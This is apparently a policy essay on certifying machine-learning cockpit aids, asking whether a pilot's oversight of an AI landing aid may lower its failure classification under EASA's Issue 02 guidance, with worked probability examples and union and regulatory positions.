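More systems are in development. In a 2026 report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues studied how to assure an AI-assisted system for lining an aircraft up with a runway. Their method builds a structured safety argument and looks for failures peculiar to machine learning. Ryan reports that EASA chose ten finalists from 50 entries for its first "AI Olympics" in September 2026, including FOR-DEC AI, the decision aid for crews. Conference attendees voted for the medal winners. A vote is a reasonable way to judge a demonstration, but evaluating a system also requires watching pilots use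 it when its advice is wrong.

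## Whether a pilot's oversight of AI counts as a mitigation

In its hazard analysis, Daedalean rated wrong landing guidance as only "major" because a pilot would notice it. An applicant who argues this way is taking credit for oversight, meaning that the safety assessment relies on the pilot to catch or override an AI-based system's error. EASA's concept paper requires that pilots be able to oversee such systems and limits how critical a machine-learning component may be. But it doesn't settle whether the pilot's oversight can justify a less severe classification, and the limit on criticality depends on that classification.

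### What Issue 02 restricts

In Issue 02 of its concept paper, EASA aims for systems containing machine learning to operate "at least as safely as traditional systems". They should pose no more risk to people and property than an equivalent conventional system, and applicants should follow existing safety assessment methods as closely as possible.

One change to those methods is that a trained model, unlike conventional software, gets an error rate. EASA wants performance metrics to give a conservative estimate of how often the model will fail, with a margin for how much worse it may do on unseen data. The agency acknowledges that it is challenging to relate these probabilities to a safety analysis. An applicant would therefore have to estimate how often a landing aid's network is wrong, but not how often the pilot checking it misses the error.

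At first, EASA will accept only applications whose machine-learning constituent contains no items at assurance levels A or B. The constituent is the part of the system that contains the trained model and the hardware and software around it. EASA says this is because it has little operational experience with its guidance and lacks means of compliance for some objectives at the strictest levels. It plans to revisit the limit later. Issue 02 is not binding, but EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects. In its 2023 AI roadmap, EASA wrote that it was already applying its first two concept papers to projects through special conditions.

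A further restriction bars applicants from reducing the assurance level of items within a machine-learning constituent, even if the items are independent of each other. If a constituent contains two networks that must agree, for example, the applicant can't lower the level of either because the other checks it. The applicant claims credit for a pilot's oversight earlier, when classifying the failure condition. If the authority accepts that a pilot will turn a catastrophe into a brief increase in workload, the function starts at level C instead of level A, and the applicant has gained a two-level reduction while complying fully with the restriction.

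The limit on levels A and B gives applicants a strong reason to do this. A landing aid may be impossible to approve if its failure is classified as hazardous or catastrophic, but the same aid is within the limit if its failure is classified as major. Boeing's classification of MCAS similarly determined whether the system needed a second sensor.

### Where the guidance mentions the pilot

If Issue 02 gives credit for oversight, it would most likely be in Section C.5, which covers "AI safety risk mitigation". EASA intends this mitigation as an extra layer of protection when developers cannot fully explain a model or show that they trained it properly. It mainly suggests monitoring the model's output in real time, disabling the system if the output is wrong, and recovering through a conventional backup. The applicant may have to show that the backup is independent of the model.

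The only role C.5 gives the pilot is to turn the function off, using a switch that may be provided "when relevant", to avoid being distracted by erroneous outputs. The switch doesn't help with errors the pilot hasn't noticed. EASA also states that the measures in C.5 cannot make up for an incomplete safety assessment. C.5 does not mention credit for a pilot who is expected to spot errors.

Chapter D adjusts the objectives mainly according to the AI level and the assurance level. A system that leaves more to the pilot usually has a lower AI level and fewer objectives to meet. Oversight can therefore reduce the developer's work, but it doesn't make any failure condition less severe, and Chapter D doesn't treat it as a mitigation either.

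Since neither part addresses the question and EASA wants to keep to existing methods, the ordinary rule on crew action probably applies. The applicant would then need to show a "reasonable expectation" that pilots will respond correctly and in time, as for a conventional system.

EASA expects people to step in when conditions go beyond those the developers designed for. The system should detect this and alert the crew, who then follow a procedure. Credit for the crew's oversight is fairly easy to justify here, because the crew knows that something is wrong. It is much harder for the crew to catch an error that the system has not detected.

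### One wrong position, three safety cases

Suppose an airliner has a camera-based landing aid similar to Daedalean's. On one approach, the aid calculates that the aircraft is 150 feet higher than it is. The display looks normal and there is no alert. If the pilot follows the guidance all the way down, the aircraft hits the ground short of the runway. If the aircraft makes one approach for every two flight hours, a limit of 10⁻⁵ such errors per flight hour allows one in 50,000 approaches.

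If the applicant assumes that the pilot will notice the network's error, the effect is a go-around and some extra work, which makes the failure condition major. The network is then allowed to be wrong once in 50,000 approaches and needs level C.

The applicant could instead add an independent monitor. A conventional program might compare the aid's position with GPS and the radio altimeter, and remove the guidance if they disagree. Wrong guidance that gets past the monitor is still catastrophic, but it now takes two failures:

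1/50,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 500 million approaches, or 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The monitor would need level A. The network could perhaps stay at level C, because the monitor is independent of it. EASA's restriction applies to items within a machine-learning constituent, and the monitor is outside it, so the wording seems to allow this arrangement. An applicant would still be wise to ask EASA before building it.

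If no monitor checks the network and the pilot is not assumed to catch its errors, a single error causes a catastrophe. The rules do not allow this, however rare the error is.

| What catches the error | Class of unannounced wrong guidance | Network may be wrong | Level needed | Within EASA's initial limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot, by assumption | Major | 1 in 50,000 approaches | C for the network | Yes |
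| An independent monitor | Catastrophic | 1 in 50,000, if the monitor misses no more than 1 in 10,000 | A for the monitor, perhaps C for the network | Probably |
| Nothing | Catastrophic | 1 in 500 million, and no single failure allowed | A for the network | No |

The network is identical in all three cases. The only difference between the first row and the last is an assumption about the pilot.

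The monitor may miss at most 1 error in 10,000, the same limit as for pilots in the earlier example of crew credit. Engineers can test a monitor on recorded approaches with artificial errors and estimate how often its hardware will fail, which they can't do for a pilot. But the monitor also has to be independent of the aid. If both took the runway's position from the same database, one wrong entry could cause errors in both.

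### Would the pilot notice?

On a clear day, the pilot's eyes are independent of the camera and the network. They are less independent in the conditions where the network is most likely to be wrong. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 5% of approaches are in haze or glare, and that 80% of the network's errors happen on those approaches. Pilots miss 1% of errors in clear air and half of them in haze. Averaged over all approaches, pilots seem to miss only about 3%:

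0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 50% ≈ 3.5%

But averaged over the approaches on which the network is actually wrong, they miss about 40%:

0.20 × 1% + 0.80 × 50% ≈ 40%

A trial that inserted errors at random would therefore make the pilot look like a much better safeguard than they are.

The pilot also needs information that contradicts the aid. In this example, the aircraft's altimeters still work and provide some. An aircraft on a normal path is about 320 feet up one nautical mile from touchdown, so a pilot who knows that figure and sees 170 on the altimeter has clear evidence of a problem. However, the pilot has to make the comparison, which the aid is meant to spare them from doing. An outline of the runway on the display would not help if it came from the same network, or if it fitted the image perfectly despite the wrong distance, as with the wrong runway width in Florida.

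A pilot who suspects the aid is wrong has little time to act. At 140 knots on a normal path, an aircraft descends about 12 feet per second. If the pilot becomes suspicious when the aid indicates 300 feet, the aircraft is actually at 150 feet, about 12 seconds from the ground. The Asiana crew had their last chance to go around at about that point. A crew on a stable approach would have a little more margin, but not enough to discuss at length which instrument is right.

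The last requirement is skill, which pilots may lose by relying on the landing aid they are supposed to check. Judging an approach by eye takes practice, which the pilot flying Asiana flight 214 lacked. An airline that adopted a landing aid would have to keep its pilots practising without it, and the aircraft's manufacturer can't guarantee that.

A warning that the aid disagrees with the altimeters would improve the pilot's chances on most of these points. But once the aircraft can make that comparison, the safety case depends mainly on the monitor that makes it, and the pilot only has to respond to an alert.

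### The case for some credit

Pilots do catch machine errors. One Lion Air crew stopped MCAS the night before the crash, and FAA pilots in Florida, whose job that day was to watch for errors, saw a runway that Daedalean's network had missed. The ECA argues that statistics rarely capture such catches, so they probably happen more often than the record shows.

Conventional equipment also gets credit for pilot oversight. Refusing that credit to machine learning would mean treating an advisory display as if it were flying the aircraft. If a traffic detector misses an aircraft, a pilot who keeps looking outside is no worse off than without the detector. Requiring level A for such a detector could keep it out of the cockpit.

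A strict refusal could also cost lives. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10 aircraft in 10 million visual approaches hit the ground short of the runway. A landing aid cuts this to 1 when its guidance is right, but it is wrong on 200 of those approaches. The total then depends on how many of the 200 errors pilots miss:

| Share of the aid's errors that pilots miss | Accidents from wrong guidance | Other accidents | Total |
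|---|---|---|---|
| No aid fitted | – | 10 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 4.5 in 100 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 in 10 | 20 | 1 | 21 |

If pilots miss 1 error in 100, the aid prevents 7 accidents out of 10. It would still fail the safety assessment, because its wrong guidance would cause catastrophes at 100 times the permitted rate.

Researchers could test whether pilots' miss rate exceeds the break-even rate of 4.5%. If they tested about 65 pilots without warning and none missed, they could be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 4.5%. Showing with the same confidence that pilots miss fewer than 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 pilots, again with no misses.

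Airlines could also check the assumption in service. In Issue 02, EASA wants applicants to set target values, thresholds and evaluation periods to make sure their design assumptions hold. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each making 1,500 approaches a year, would have about 30 of these errors a year. If pilots caught every one for three years, their miss rate would very likely be below 3.3%.

EASA's test, as it stands, is whether the system is as safe as an equivalent traditional one. For an airliner, that would be a radio beam or satellite guidance, so the test does not allow this comparison with an unaided pilot. An applicant who could show a large benefit would still have a good argument. In a 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA accepts that some AI applications reduce existing risks or allow safety improvements that conventional methods could not achieve.

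### The problem with rare errors

The case for counting a pilot's oversight as a mitigation is weaker for a good landing aid than for a mediocre one. A pilot who flies 300 approaches a year for 30 years makes 9,000 in a career. If the aid is wrong once in 50,000 approaches, about five pilots in six will retire without ever seeing it fail. It is hard to stay alert for such a rare failure, and reasonable people would stop looking for it.

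EASA expects that as AI-based systems become more reliable, end users will rely on them without fully understanding their limits, making an error more likely when the system fails. The agency also expects pilots to accept wrong outputs more often as systems move from Level 1B to 2A and then to 2B.

One of its ethics objectives nevertheless calls for the applicant to ensure that the system "bears no risk of creating over-reliance". It is hard to see how any useful system could meet that literally. If authorities read it as a requirement only to limit over-reliance, the applicant still has to say how much over-reliance remains and how it affects the safety case.

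Evidence from conventional automation supports the concern. Pilots in simulators often missed mode changes, and the Asiana crew trusted a function that was not working. The TCAS data are more worrying, because few crews in level flight promptly followed an advisory that specified the maneuver. A pilot who must detect an unannounced error and then choose a response will probably do worse. The comparison is imperfect, because a pilot on final approach should be more alert than one in cruise.

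Airlines could give pilots practice by inserting wrong guidance into simulator sessions. This would improve their skill and teach them what an error looks like. It is less likely to improve their vigilance, since pilots in a simulator expect trouble.

Too little trust is also a problem. A pilot who distrusts the aid may abandon good approaches or follow their own worse judgement. Training that only warns pilots about the aid's errors could therefore make the aid less useful.

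Credit for pilot oversight seems justified for failures that the system announces, and for large errors that pilots can see from an independent source with time to spare. It does not seem justified for an error that looks right on the display and leaves the pilot only a few seconds to respond. Under the existing standard, an applicant could claim credit in either case.

### Independent checks and a human "in the loop"

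EASA told the Asia-Pacific authorities that a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that the human role has to be clear and workable, which includes training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery. The landing aid in the example could provide training and an easy override, but it does not alert the pilot to the wrong position, so the pilot's role would be incomplete by EASA's list.

In the same paper, EASA sets out when an AI tool used by an approved organisation needs qualification, meaning formal evidence that users can rely on it. A tool may not need any if someone or something fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. Ryan reports that Xcert AI, which helps engineers work through certification requirements, was a finalist at EASA's September conference. Such a tool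 might not need qualification if an engineer checked every answer against the regulations.

This principle comes closer to giving credit for oversight than anything in C.5, because a check outside the tool reduces what EASA demands of the tool. But it concerns organisations' tools, and a pilot would rarely meet its conditions. The engineer can take a day to redo the work from the original sources, while a pilot on approach has seconds, checks only part of what the aid has calculated, and may be looking at the aid's own display. If EASA applied the words "fully and independently" to the cockpit, the pilot would count as a check on few advisory systems.

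### What the pilots' unions want

The ECA and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) have published a joint position on AI. Its main principle, according to African Pilot (2026), is that accountability and authority must align. People responsible for the outcome of a flight should understand the systems they use and have control over them that matches that responsibility. The two groups say AI should remain a support tool, not an "executive agent".

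This principle is useful for deciding whether to credit a pilot's oversight as a mitigation. A safety case that relies on the pilot to catch an error makes the pilot responsible for catching it. If the design doesn't give the pilot the information and time to do so, the pilot has responsibility without control. The Asiana and 737 MAX crews were in roughly that position.

The ECA goes further in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article about EASA's proposed rules. It wants humans to remain the sole decision-makers, with full oversight at all times, and warns against rules that could give AI systems even limited operational authority in safety-critical contexts. That would seem to exclude Level 2B, at which the pilot's authority is only partial. The ECA also considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they reach their decisions. EASA would instead use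 C.5 to add a layer of protection when developers cannot fully explain a model.

The ECA also wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aviation system. That demand is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether a pilot's oversight should count as a mitigation, since the standards for other systems already allow applicants to rely on the crew. The unions would need to argue for a stricter rule on crew credit in general, or explain why a neural network's errors are harder to catch than those of other systems. They have some basis for the second argument, because a network can be wrong in ways its developers did not anticipate, and a pilot can't learn to recognise an error that nobody has described.

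### How the AI Act reaches the cockpit

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard, override or stop it. The article applies to aviation indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation to require the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI safety components.

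EASA is drafting those rules. On 10 November 2025, it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a set of detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the notice covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA expects the proposed rules to maintain the current level of safety.

EASA told Halldale that the proposal initially limits how critical AI systems may be and rules out learning during operation. Developers would retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled change. The proposal also aims to ensure that operators understand a system's limits and can intervene safely.

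An applicant could meet the design requirement that pilots be able to intervene by providing a clear display and an override button. Credit for oversight depends on what pilots will do, and providing a button doesn't show that anyone will press it in time. Article 14 obliges designers to make oversight possible but doesn't establish how much risk the oversight removes, so compliance with it is not evidence that pilots will catch errors.

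### The second proposal

NPA 2025-07 is generic, and the details for each part of aviation are to follow in a second proposal. EASA could most naturally deal with credit for oversight there. According to EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the project, the agency intends to amend the regulations on initial airworthiness, air operations and aircrew, along with the related certification specifications. Credit for oversight affects all of these, because the manufacturer assumes that pilots can oversee the AI and the airline has to train them to do so. A rule could, for example, require any credit in the safety assessment to appear as a training requirement.

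The second proposal is late. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) scheduled it for the first quarter of 2026, and another for aerodromes and other areas for the fourth. Comments on the first proposal closed only in March, and on 10 September Ryan described the second as still to come. Under the plan, the agency would finalise both the generic rules and the rules for the main aviation domains in 2027, which now looks optimistic for the domain rules.

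The delay matters less if approvals are also slow. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 or 3A system before 2035. If so, the first decisions about credit will concern Level 1 aids, which leave the pilot with full authority. Applicants can also most easily claim for these aids that the pilot will catch any error.

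### The American roadmap and the draft industry standard

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles rather than requirements. It favours introducing AI step by step, starting where the risk is low, and distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which changes in use. It also advises against personifying AI, because doing so can blur who is responsible for the system. EASA's "virtual co-pilot" is an example of the language the FAA wants to avoid. A pilot who thinks of a system as a colleague may also expect it to notice and admit its mistakes.

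Much of the technical detail is likely to come from industry. A joint working group of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE has been drafting a development standard for machine learning in aviation, ED-324/ARP6983. EASA planned to use the group's progress to complete the means of compliance in Issue 02. The standard could give authorities more confidence in the trained model and eventually help justify raising the limit above level C. But a development standard, like the assurance levels for conventional software, is a way to grade engineers' work. An applicant could follow it completely and still have no evidence about whether a pilot would notice a 150-foot position error.
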